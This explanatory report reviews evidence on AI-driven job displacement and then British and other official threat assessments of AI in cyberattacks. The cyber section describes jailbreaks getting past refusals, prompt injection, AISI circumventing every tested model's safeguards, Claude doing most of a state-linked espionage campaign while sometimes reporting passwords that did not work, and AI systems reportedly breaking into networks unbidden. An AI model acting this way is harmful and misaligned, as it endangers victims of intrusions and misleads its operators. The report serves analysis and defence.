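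Job displacement means workers lose their jobs because a machine does the work. Most of the numbers that circulated in 2023 measured exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, but people often quoted them as if they were forecasts of displacement.

### How economists rated tasks

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) rated the tasks in American jobs by whether a language model could speed them up, and economists still use its ratings. The title is a pun, since economists also use GPT to mean "general-purpose technology", one that spreads through the whole economy, such as the steam engine. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which stood to benefit from the comparison.

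They started from O*NET, an American database that breaks 1,016 occupations down into 19,265 tasks. For each task they asked whether access to a language model could cut the time a person needs by at least half, with no loss of quality. There were three possible ratings:

- **No exposure:** the model would save little or no time, or would make the result worse.
- **Direct exposure:** ChatGPT or a similar model could halve the time on its own.
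- **Exposure with software:** the model could halve the time only if someone first built further software around it.

The raters were GPT-4, the paper's authors, and annotators who had already reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. The human raters therefore knew the models well but had no special knowledge of most of the jobs. The annotators often rated a general activity without knowing which occupation it belonged to. For example, online merchants and casino cashiers share the activity "execute sales or other financial transactions", although the merchant does it on a computer and the cashier hands over the money in person. The paper acknowledges both problems, and also that its whole analysis would fail if jobs cannot really be divided into separate tasks.

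"GPTs are GPTs" scored each occupation by counting directly exposed tasks in full and tasks that needed extra software at half weight. By this measure, about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The 19% figure depends heavily on the half weight. By the human raters' labels, only 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to the language model alone, but up to 49% did when tasks that needed extra software counted in full.

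Exposure was generally higher in better-paid occupations. Jobs that required programming and writing scored higher than jobs that relied on science and critical thinking. This differed from the usual picture of automation, in which machines replace people doing routine manual work. It may help explain why the subject so interested journalists and officials, whose own jobs involve a lot of writing.

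Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when anyone would adopt the technology. Their definition of exposure also did not distinguish helping a worker from replacing one.

### The 300 million jobs

The best-known estimate of 2023 came from the bank Goldman Sachs, in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, dated 26 March 2023. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues also began with O*NET, but they judged 39 broad work activities instead of thousands of tasks. They classified 13 as open to automation and assumed that AI could handle them up to the fourth of seven levels of difficulty. They excluded jobs with a lot of physical or outdoor work. On these assumptions, AI could automate about a quarter of current work in the United States, including 46% of office and administrative work but only 6% of construction.

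The economists then extended the estimate to the rest of the world, adjusting for each country's mix of industries and assuming no effect on farming in emerging economies. They arrived at 18% of all work, the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs.

The number is in full-time equivalents, so it adds up fractions of jobs. If AI could do 18% of the work of each of 1,000 employees, this method would count 180 full-time jobs as exposed, even though every employee still had most of their work to do. The report also included a rougher estimate that comes closer to measuring displacement. For illustration, the economists assumed that AI would replace workers where at least half of the tasks were exposed and assist them where 10 to 49% were. Under those assumptions, 7% of American employment would be replaced, 63% assisted and 30% unaffected.

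Goldman Sachs' own summary, *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*, led with growth and said that not all of the automated work would lead to layoffs. But on 29 March SHRM, an American association of human resources managers, reported in *300 Million Jobs on AI Chopping Block* (2023) that the bank's economists had predicted 300 million jobs "could be eliminated". It added that new jobs had historically made up for lost ones.

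Two international organisations published estimates that summer. In *Generative AI and Jobs*, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, estimated that about 75 million jobs, or 2.3% of world employment, were in occupations whose tasks were consistently highly exposed to generative AI. The share was 5.5% in high-income countries and 0.4% in low-income ones, because clerical work, the most exposed category, is much rarer there. The ILO expected AI mainly to assist workers in a further 13% of jobs. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported in its *Employment Outlook 2023* that 27% of jobs in its member states were in occupations at high risk of automation from all technologies, including robots.

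Estimates available to ministers in 2023 put the share of jobs at stake at 2%, 7%, 18% or 27%, and each came from a reputable institution. The institutions covered different countries and disagreed about what to count, and none had based its estimate on observed job losses.

### From time saved to jobs lost

Suppose an occupation consists of ten tasks that take equal time. Five are directly exposed, so the occupation would be among the 19% in Eloundou and colleagues' estimate. If AI halves the time those five take, the worker needs 5 units of time for the unexposed tasks and 2.5 for the exposed ones, or 7.5 instead of 10. Labour per unit of output falls by 25%.

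The effect on employment depends on how much more of the product customers buy. If demand is fixed, for instance because the law requires every company to file one annual return, employers need 25% fewer workers. But if competition forces firms to pass on their savings, the price also falls by 25%, and customers may buy more.

Economists measure this response with the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity, ε, is the same at every price, the change multiplies employment by 0.75^(1−ε).

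| Elasticity of demand | Change in output | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −25% |
| 0.5 | +15% | −13% |
| 1 | +33% | none |
| 2 | +78% | +33% |

If the price elasticity of demand is one, customers spend the same total amount whatever the price, so at unchanged wages the firms can pay the same number of workers. If it is above one, the occupation grows even though each unit of output needs less labour. The same technology, with the same exposure score, can therefore shrink an occupation by a quarter or enlarge it by a third, depending on the elasticity.

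The calculation treats labour as the only cost, which biases its estimate of employment upward. If wages are half of the cost and other costs stay the same, a 25% saving in labour lowers the price by only 12.5%. With an elasticity of one, sales then rise by about 14%, which is not enough to offset the saving in labour, so employment falls by about 14%. It would fall further if firms kept part of the saving as profit.

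However, the calculation leaves out new kinds of work. Goldman Sachs cited research by the economist David Autor showing that 60% of today's workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of permanent mass unemployment. It offers less reassurance to a 50-year-old translator, because the new occupations appeared over eight decades and mostly employed people other than the workers who had been displaced.

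### Experiments with writers and support agents

Exposure ratings are guesses about how much time AI could save, and experiments can check them. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran one of the first such experiments, described in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They recruited 453 university-educated professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers, and gave each two short writing tasks typical of their work, such as a press release or a delicate email. Everyone did the first task unaided. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT for the second, and experienced people from the same professions graded the results.

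The people with ChatGPT took 40% less time on average, and their grades were 18% higher. Those who had done badly on the first task gained the most, so the gap between strong and weak writers narrowed. Because Noy and Zhang assigned ChatGPT at random, they could attribute these differences to it with some confidence. But the tasks were short and didn't require knowing a client's history or what a colleague had promised last week, and a large part of most office jobs depends on such knowledge.

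In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents doing their ordinary jobs. A large software company had given its agents a tool that suggested replies during customer chats, which the agents could accept, edit or ignore. The company introduced the tool gradually, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting.

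With the tool, agents resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced hardly improved. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. The economists thought the tool worked partly by passing on the habits of the best agents, whose conversations its developers had used to train it. The study was much more realistic than a writing test, but it covered only one company and one type of job.

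A government that wants growth can point to workers who produced more, gained some of the benefits of experience sooner and, at the software company, were less likely to quit. A worker who fears for her job can point out that if agents resolve 14% more problems per hour, the company can handle the same number of problems with about 12% fewer hours. Cheaper support probably does not cause many more software faults, so demand for it may be close to the fixed case in the table. In the working-paper version of the writing experiment, about two-thirds of the people with ChatGPT reported submitting its first answer without editing it, so an employer might ask what they had added.

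Neither study could settle the matter, because neither tested the effect on the number of workers. The finding that novices gain most does not settle it either. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) points out that a firm whose junior staff become faster can run a smaller junior team, or keep the team and do more or better work. A tool that makes beginners more useful might also make firms more willing to hire them, or let firms fill skilled jobs with lower-paid workers.

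### Layoff counts and the writers' strike

The first direct counts of displaced workers were small. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts in the United States, began listing AI as a reason in May 2023 and counted 3,900 such cuts that month. By the end of the year it had counted 4,247, out of more than 700,000 announced cuts. The count relies on the reasons employers give, and employers have motives to overstate or understate AI's role. Blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to weak sales, but it may anger the remaining staff.

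About 11,500 film and television writers in the Writers Guild of America went on strike on 2 May 2023 for 148 days, mainly over pay in the streaming era but also over AI. Under their new contract, studios may not treat AI as the author of a script or require writers to use it, and must tell writers when they give them AI-generated material. Writers may use AI themselves if the studio agrees. The strike is evidence that one exposed profession took the threat seriously and that a strong union could win protections, but it does not show that studios had replaced any writers with AI.

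Displacement would probably appear first among freelancers, because a client can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. Demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24%. Two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, found no clear relationship between AI and overall employment.

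### Young workers in American payroll data

The most discussed employment evidence comes from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The title compares workers aged 22 to 25 to the canaries that miners once took underground as an early warning of gas. The economists first published their findings in August 2025 and updated them a year later.

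They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, using the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, and found no widespread displacement overall. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% even in the most exposed group.

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds, however, has fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the two most exposed groups of occupations, while growing by about 10% in the three less exposed groups. The exposed occupations therefore employ 19% fewer young workers than they would if they had grown at the same rate as the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 in November 2022). The gap was 15% in data up to July 2025, so it is widening. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

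This gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Among young workers, the rate at which people left their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Strictly speaking, this is not job displacement, since the people affected never had the jobs, and a count of layoffs would miss them. Pay hardly changed.

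Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why beginners would suffer from a tool that helped them most in the customer-support study. They suggest that AI is a good substitute for knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, but a complement to knowledge that comes from practice. If so, the two findings are compatible, because a firm whose novices work much better with the tool needs fewer of them.

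Usage data give this explanation some support. Anthropic publishes an index of how people use its chatbot, Claude. The index separates conversations in which users hand a task over to Claude from those in which they work on it together. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users most often handed tasks over, but there was no such pattern in occupations where they most often worked with Claude. However, Claude itself sorted the conversations, and its users may not be typical workers.

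The comparison with older workers rules out some explanations. A slump in demand for software, for example, should have affected experienced programmers as well as new ones. But young people always depend more on new hiring, and American firms have been hiring and dismissing fewer people since 2022. A general slowdown like this would hurt beginners most even without generative AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues list three further weaknesses. Employment in exposed and unexposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and the ADP clients in the sample are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed jobs. Education also accounts for much of the result. Without adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to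 the least exposed. When the economists compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference shrank to 9 points and was only marginally significant.

It is unclear how to interpret the effect of education. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates in those years, in which case estimates that don't adjust for education overstate AI's effect. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the economists are trying to measure. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

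### Remote work as a rival explanation

Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed higher interest rates for the decline. Some occupations are more sensitive to interest rates than others, but when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this, the 18-point difference did not change. Remote work has proved to be a much stronger alternative explanation.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that people who blame AI have overlooked the move to working from home. Learning on the job and supervising a beginner are both harder when the team is rarely in the same room. Firms hire juniors partly because they expect them to become productive seniors, so juniors are a worse investment if they learn more slowly and take up more of their seniors' time. Firms that moved to remote work would then prefer experienced applicants, regardless of their views on chatbots.

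AI and remote work affected mostly the same occupations. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for both AI exposure and remote work, while electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. Across all occupations, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In a study that measures only AI exposure, an apparent effect of AI may therefore be due to remote work.

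Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, high AI exposure and high suitability for remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms that had actually advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors from 2023 to 2025.

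The timing of the fall in junior hiring is also evidence against AI as its cause. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that the fall seems to have started about six months before ChatGPT's release. Even in September 2023, ten months after the release, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*. The economist Joshua Mask also found no consistent negative effects in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University (2026), where he teaches.

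Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a partial answer. When they added Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work to their calculation, the relative fall in young people's employment shrank only from 18 points to 15. They also found that by November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to about their pre-pandemic position relative to other occupations, so the later fall was more than a return to normal. The gap kept growing until mid-2026, as one would expect if more firms were using better AI.

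The two teams reach different results partly because they measure different things. Lambert and Schindler look at the junior share of new hires in four countries up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues count everyone aged 22 to 25 on the payrolls of a particular set of American firms. Attempts to separate the effects of AI exposure and remote work are also fragile, because the two are highly correlated and most of the information comes from the minority of occupations where they differ. Lambert and Schindler say they have not ruled out large effects of AI on the labour market. Their evidence is a strong reason not to attribute the whole 19% gap to AI, but it does not show that AI's share is zero.

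Both causes may be acting together. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* proposes that the pandemic split junior office jobs into routine pieces that people exchanged in machine-readable form. A firm that already handles a trainee's work as a queue of written requests can more easily send those requests to a language model.

### Recent graduates in the summer of 2026

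If AI is reducing the number of entry-level professional jobs, new graduates should be struggling to find work. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that he expected more displacement by now than has occurred. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) cites both men and looks for the effect in the summer of 2026. Fairlie and Wu thought that summer might be the first in which enough firms used AI for an effect to be visible.

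Fairlie and Wu used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official American unemployment rate, and selected people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, because so many people leave university at once. Comparing summer with the previous winter would therefore show a large rise every year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with previous summers.

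Fairlie and Wu found no spike in young graduates' unemployment, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Because the official rate excludes people who have given up looking for work, they also calculated a rate that included young people who wanted a job but were not searching. This rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it also showed no significant increase in 2026. They did find some evidence that unemployment was related to remote work.

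This result and the payroll study can both be right. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now manages a shop is not counted in the exposed occupations in ADP's data, but she is counted as employed in the government's survey. In ADP's own sample, growth in less exposed jobs nearly made up for the losses, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%. The harm would then be worse first jobs and perhaps slower careers, which an unemployment rate does not measure. The survey's samples of young graduates are also fairly small, so it could miss a modest effect. If AI had already begun to raise graduate unemployment in 2024 or 2025, the earlier summers would also be a poor baseline.

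The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the last three years among young Americans with and without degrees. Those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, so a general slowdown would explain the rise in both groups better than language models do. AI could still have had a smaller, separate effect on graduates.

### Evidence from Europe and Canada

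Comparisons with other countries are useful because their interest rates, universities and labour laws differ from those in the United States. So far the results are as divided as the American ones.

The pattern in France most closely matches the American one. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France on 8 October 2026, that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to generative AI. Bertheau (2026) puts the fall since late 2022 at 28.3% for people aged 21 to 29 in the most exposed occupations, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed, in *Après ChatGPT, moins d'embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l'avenir*. As in America, firms were also ending fewer contracts.

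In Germany, the ifo Institute reported in November that full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14% since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Total employment grew by 1.8% in the most exposed occupations and shrank by 6.4% in the least exposed, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). The institute's researchers warned that a smaller generation of young people and longer training might explain some of the fall among the young.

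In September, Eurofound, an EU agency, reached a different conclusion, which Infobae also reported. It studied all 27 member states and sorted occupations by how much workers actually used AI, rather than how much they could use it. The share of young people who were newly hired fell from 17.9% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2025, but the share among people aged 30 to 49 fell slightly more in proportion, from 10.2% to 8.9%. Among newly hired young people, the share entering occupations with heavy AI use rose from 27.7% in 2019 to 30.3% in 2025. However, Eurofound defined young people as those aged 15 to 29, and a group that wide could hide worse outcomes for people in their early twenties.

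The Canadian figures give the least support to the idea that AI is to blame. Between the six months before November 2022 and the six months before August 2026, the youth hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. The rate for coding jobs dropped more sharply, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had exceeded 5% around 2020 and 2021. Tahsin Mehdi, a researcher at Statistics Canada, suggested that firms were correcting for overhiring during the pandemic. In HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, he also says that the effect of AI is hard to separate from the effects of American tariffs and changes in immigration.

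Most of these studies compare occupations, and an occupation's exposure doesn't show which employers use AI. Bergeaud and colleagues made a more direct comparison, between French firms that reported intensive AI use and the rest, and found no significant difference in total employment. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that are already growing may be the most likely to do so. If adopters then take customers from competitors without AI, and the competitors cut staff, employment can hold steady or grow at the adopters while the industry as a whole loses jobs.

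## Cyberattacks: official threat assessments and later incidents

Nobody has a reliable count of cyberattacks that involve AI, because attackers hide their work, many victims don't disclose attacks, and investigators usually cannot tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote a fraudulent email. Governments therefore rely heavily on threat assessments, in which an intelligence, police or security body judges how likely a threat is. British officials have published several about AI since 2023. Many of their judgements include a probability and an end date, and some of those dates have passed.

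### What "unlikely" means in a threat assessment

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which accompanied the October discussion paper, contains the most specific British forecasts of 2023. Officials drew on research, intelligence assessments, expert opinion and public sources, and excluded military uses. They looked only about 18 months ahead because the technology was changing quickly and experts did not agree on how to measure it.

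The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, works in a similar way. According to the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), its analysts combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources, and consult experts in government and industry. They then publish a short list of key judgements. Outsiders cannot inspect the classified material, so they must take the conclusions partly on trust.

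Words such as "unlikely" mean different things to different people, so both bodies use a fixed scale, which the UK government printed at the end of Annex B:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

A "realistic possibility", for example, means close to even odds, which is more likely than the phrase suggests. About three in ten "unlikely" events should happen, so one that does is weak evidence against the forecaster. A long series of forecasts is a better test. If analysts call ten events "highly likely", one or two should not happen.

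Officials did not attach a probability to every forecast in Annex B. They judged it "unlikely", meaning a 25 to 35% chance, that generative AI would fully automate computer hacking by 2025. But they wrote only that criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in using it to create novel malware (malicious software) than to use it for crimes such as fraud and impersonation, and "less likely" is not on the probability scale. Their forecast that unanticipated threats would "almost certainly" emerge was very unlikely to be wrong.

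### What officials expected attackers to do with AI

In its discussion paper, the UK government expected AI mostly to make existing kinds of cyberattack faster, more effective and more numerous. The US government shared some of this concern, and its executive order listed powerful cyber capabilities among the features of a dangerous model.

Officials worried first about people with little skill, who could ask a chatbot to explain a technique, criticise a plan or find information about a target. Developers trained their models to refuse such requests, but users often got round the refusals with specially worded prompts (jailbreaks). Even when jailbroken, the models of 2023 gave limited help because they often invented things or gave useless answers.

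Skilled attackers had less to learn from a chatbot, but it could save them time. Users of underground forums claimed that ChatGPT helped them quickly rewrite malware in other programming languages. Their claims are weak evidence of how well this worked, because people on such forums have reasons to boast.

The concern about phishing and impersonation was better founded, because most attackers get into an organisation by deceiving someone who works there. *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* (Janjeva, Harris and colleagues, 2023) drew on interviews with more than 50 experts in government, universities, industry and civil society, and found a clear consensus that AI would help fraudsters. Until then, fraudsters had mostly sent crude messages to huge numbers of people, with a low rate of success. With a language model, they could write a convincing message for each person and still send a great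 many.

The experts agreed much less about cloned voices. Some thought voice cloning was effectively a solved technical problem. One objected that a cloned voice may fool a frightened relative on the phone but not someone who examines the recording closely. Janjeva and colleagues also found no reliable way to measure how convincing a cloned voice is, and noted that much of the evidence in the media was anecdotal.

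Products that contain AI can also have new weaknesses. Someone might corrupt a model's training data, extract confidential information from the model, or plant text that the model follows as instructions (prompt injection). The danger grows when a company connects the model to its email or payment systems. Employees can also leak information without any attacker. One study that Janjeva and colleagues cite found that about 11% of what employees pasted into ChatGPT was sensitive.

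The UK government also thought future systems might carry out attacks by themselves. This was the most speculative part of the concern, since the AI agents of 2023 could rarely finish much simpler tasks. For the long term, Janjeva and colleagues worried more about new types of attack that even the best hackers would not have thought of and defenders would not know how to stop.

### Why defenders might gain as much

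AI models that help attackers find flaws in software can also help its owners find them. Software companies have some advantages, because they can search their own code before selling it and fix a flaw once for every customer. The UK government expected AI to help defenders notice unusual activity, scan software and detect disloyal staff. It knew that defenders were already spending heavily on such tools, and it said the eventual balance between attack and defence was uncertain.

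Officials thought defence might fall behind attack in the short term. The models of 2023 could already write persuasive emails for attackers, but finding and repairing software flaws reliably might require much better models.

Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. Janjeva and colleagues point out that an attacker loses little when a model writes malware that does not work, but a similar error by a defender can let an intruder in. False alarms are another problem for defenders. If a company's systems record a billion events, one of which is an intrusion, and a detector wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless events, staff would have a million false alarms to check. The security company Sophos (2026) reports that language models can cut the investigation of a familiar type of attack from hours to minutes, but do not replace the specialised systems that detect suspicious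 events.

Defenders also need time to apply security fixes after a software company releases them. Every customer has to install the fix, and a hospital may be unable to switch off the machine that needs it. Attackers can study the same announcement and look for customers who are still unprotected. AI could therefore make a well-run bank safer while making a poorly funded clinic less safe, so it may be a mistake to look for one balance between attack and defence that applies to everyone.

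### Europol's paper and the criminal chatbots of 2023

The NCSC discussed ChatGPT in a blog post on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. The agency expected language models to help criminals write convincing phishing emails, including in languages they did not speak. It was less worried about malware, because an expert might find it easier to write a program from scratch than to correct one that a model had written badly.

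Later that month Europol, the EU's police agency, published *ChatGPT: The Impact of Large Language Models on Law Enforcement*. Its specialists had explored how criminals might abuse the chatbot, and were most concerned about fraud, disinformation and cybercrime. They thought it could be very useful to a criminal with little technical knowledge, but acknowledged that the information it gave was already on the internet. The exercise was a reasonable way to find out what ChatGPT would do for a determined user, but it could not measure how many criminals were using the chatbot or whether they did better with it than with a search engine.

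In July 2023 the email security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot that a seller was advertising on a criminal forum as a version of ChatGPT without its restrictions. The seller said he had built it on GPT-J, an open model from 2021 that was far weaker than GPT-4. SlashNext had WormGPT write an email pressing an employee to pay a false invoice and found the result persuasive. Another seller soon advertised a product called FraudGPT.

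There were good reasons to doubt how much these products could do. SlashNext sold protection against such emails, and most of the other claims came from people trying to sell the chatbots to criminals. When Sophos researchers read several criminal forums later that year, they found many users sceptical of AI, and some who suspected that the new chatbots were scams aimed at their buyers. The products are evidence that sellers saw a market for an unrestricted chatbot, but not good evidence that one could produce dangerous malware in 2023.

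### From phishing to software flaws: the NCSC in 2024 and 2025

In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It expected the effect to be uneven, and estimated how much "uplift", or improvement over existing tools, each type of attacker would gain from AI. On its scale, "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift".

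| Part of an attack | Most capable states | Other capable states, organised crime, and companies selling to states | Less skilled criminals and activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching a target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and getting passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Writing malicious tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
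| Moving through a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC expected AI to help novice attackers most with deceiving people, and not at all with the difficult task of moving through a network after breaking in. It thought more advanced uses would remain limited to attackers with money, expertise and good data, and were unlikely before 2025. It assumed there would be no major breakthrough in AI during the period it covered, and recommended keeping that assumption under review.

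The emphasis had changed by May 2025, when the NCSC published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The NCSC now considered it highly likely that the most significant development would be in finding and exploiting software flaws. In 2024 it had put deception first and expected AI to give only limited help with such flaws, mainly to attackers who were already capable. The 2025 report also raised concerns about the AI products that organisations were installing, which the earlier assessment had not covered. It warned that some developers might put an early release ahead of security.

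The NCSC still expected serious attacks to require human involvement, and judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" to 2027. Annex B had given the same probability to fully automated hacking by 2025. The two forecasts are not quite equivalent, because automating an attack on a neglected home computer might count as hacking, but few would call it an advanced attack.

The NCSC saw only a remote chance, at most 5%, that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. It therefore thought that a divide would almost certainly open between systems that kept up with the threat and a large number that did not. It also saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. That forecast assumed that defences would improve late or not at all, so it would not be wrong if operators acted in time and critical systems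 did not become more vulnerable.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic had discovered the campaign in September. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people intervened at perhaps four to six important points in each operation.

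By this account, the campaign was mostly automated, but people chose the targets, built the software that directed Claude and approved the most important steps. A percentage of the work is an imperfect measure of automation, because an attacker may complete a hundred routine tasks but succeed or fail on one decision. Anthropic conceded that Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

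Several security specialists doubted the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, criticised Anthropic for not publishing the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same attackers. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else did. Others suspected that the account was marketing, as critics of the extinction statement had suspected of that statement in 2023.

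Anthropic had the best evidence, because it could read what the attackers had asked Claude to do. But it did not name the victims, and outsiders could check very little. The report is fairly good evidence that a capable group used a commercial model to carry out much of an operation, though the figure of 80 to 90% is much less certain.

This episode does not contradict Annex B's forecast about automated hacking, however its deadline is read. The forecast covered the 18 months from October 2023, a period that ended in the spring of 2025, before Anthropic noticed the campaign. Even if "by 2025" includes the whole year, people were still directing the most prominent case.

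The NCSC's forecast to 2027 has held up less well. By the summer of 2026, AI systems had broken into real networks without anyone telling them to (see the section on human control). No criminal or spy was behind those intrusions, and it is debatable whether they were advanced, but they suggest that a person no longer has to direct each stage of an attack.

### Tests of what the models could do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, tests models directly. Its staff give a model a task, such as finding a weakness in a program, and let it work without help, usually repeating this ten times. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of the tasks that a person with less than a year's experience could do. Two years later they completed half on average, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2025, for the first time, a model tested by AISI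 completed a task that would normally require more than ten years' experience.

Another measure is how long a task would take a human expert. In early 2023, models succeeded about half the time on cyber tasks that would take an expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they could complete tasks that would take an expert more than an hour. AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling at least every eight months.

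A complete attack is harder than separate tasks because an intruder has to get through one stage after another. AISI therefore built simulated networks, called cyber ranges. One had nine stages, and AISI published results for the first three, which models attempted separately. The models increasingly completed the easiest stage but rarely completed the other two.

When an attack has many stages, improvement that looks gradual on separate tasks can produce a sudden change in how often a model completes the whole attack. If a model had an even chance at each of nine stages, and one failure ended the attempt, it would complete the attack about once in 500 attempts. With a 90% chance at each stage, it would succeed nearly 39% of the time. Models that can recover from a failed step would do better than these figures.

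AISI warned that it might be underestimating the models. When its researchers spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one leading model, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by almost ten percentage points, and a well-funded attacker could do similar work. The tests could also make the models look more dangerous than they are, because a model can fail nine times and still earn credit for succeeding on the tenth attempt, while a real attacker has to stay hidden and may have only one chance.

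AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had tested before. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, quoted this finding in an open letter to business leaders on 15 April 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. Anthropic first gave Mythos to some large technology firms so that they could fix flaws in their software. AISI also estimated that capabilities were now doubling every four months instead of every eight, which means growing eightfold in a year instead of almost threefold.

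AISI also reported rapid progress by AI agents on realistic attack scenarios. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which AISI wrote with the NCSC, mentions this progress and explains how defenders could use the same abilities to strengthen their systems and detect intruders.

*The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, published by New Zealand's NCSC the same spring, was more reserved. It attributed to Anthropic the claim that Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks by itself. It said other leading models could find flaws but did not automate turning them into attacks. Its main advice was still to keep ordinary security controls in good order.

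In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first time it had given one of its models that rating. The 2025 edition of its safety framework reserved the rating for a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Annex B had judged full automation unlikely by 2025, and within two years of that date OpenAI considered one of its own models capable of it or close to it. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement of what Astra can do, not a report that anyone has used it in an attack.

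How soon criminals get such abilities depends partly on safeguards. AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested by late 2025, though the time needed varied widely. Companies had defended their models much better against requests about biological weapons than against most other harmful requests. Open models are even harder to restrict because anyone can download and alter them. AISI cited estimates that they were four to eight months behind the best closed models. If that gap persists, keeping a dangerous model private gives defenders several months to prepare, but probably not several years.

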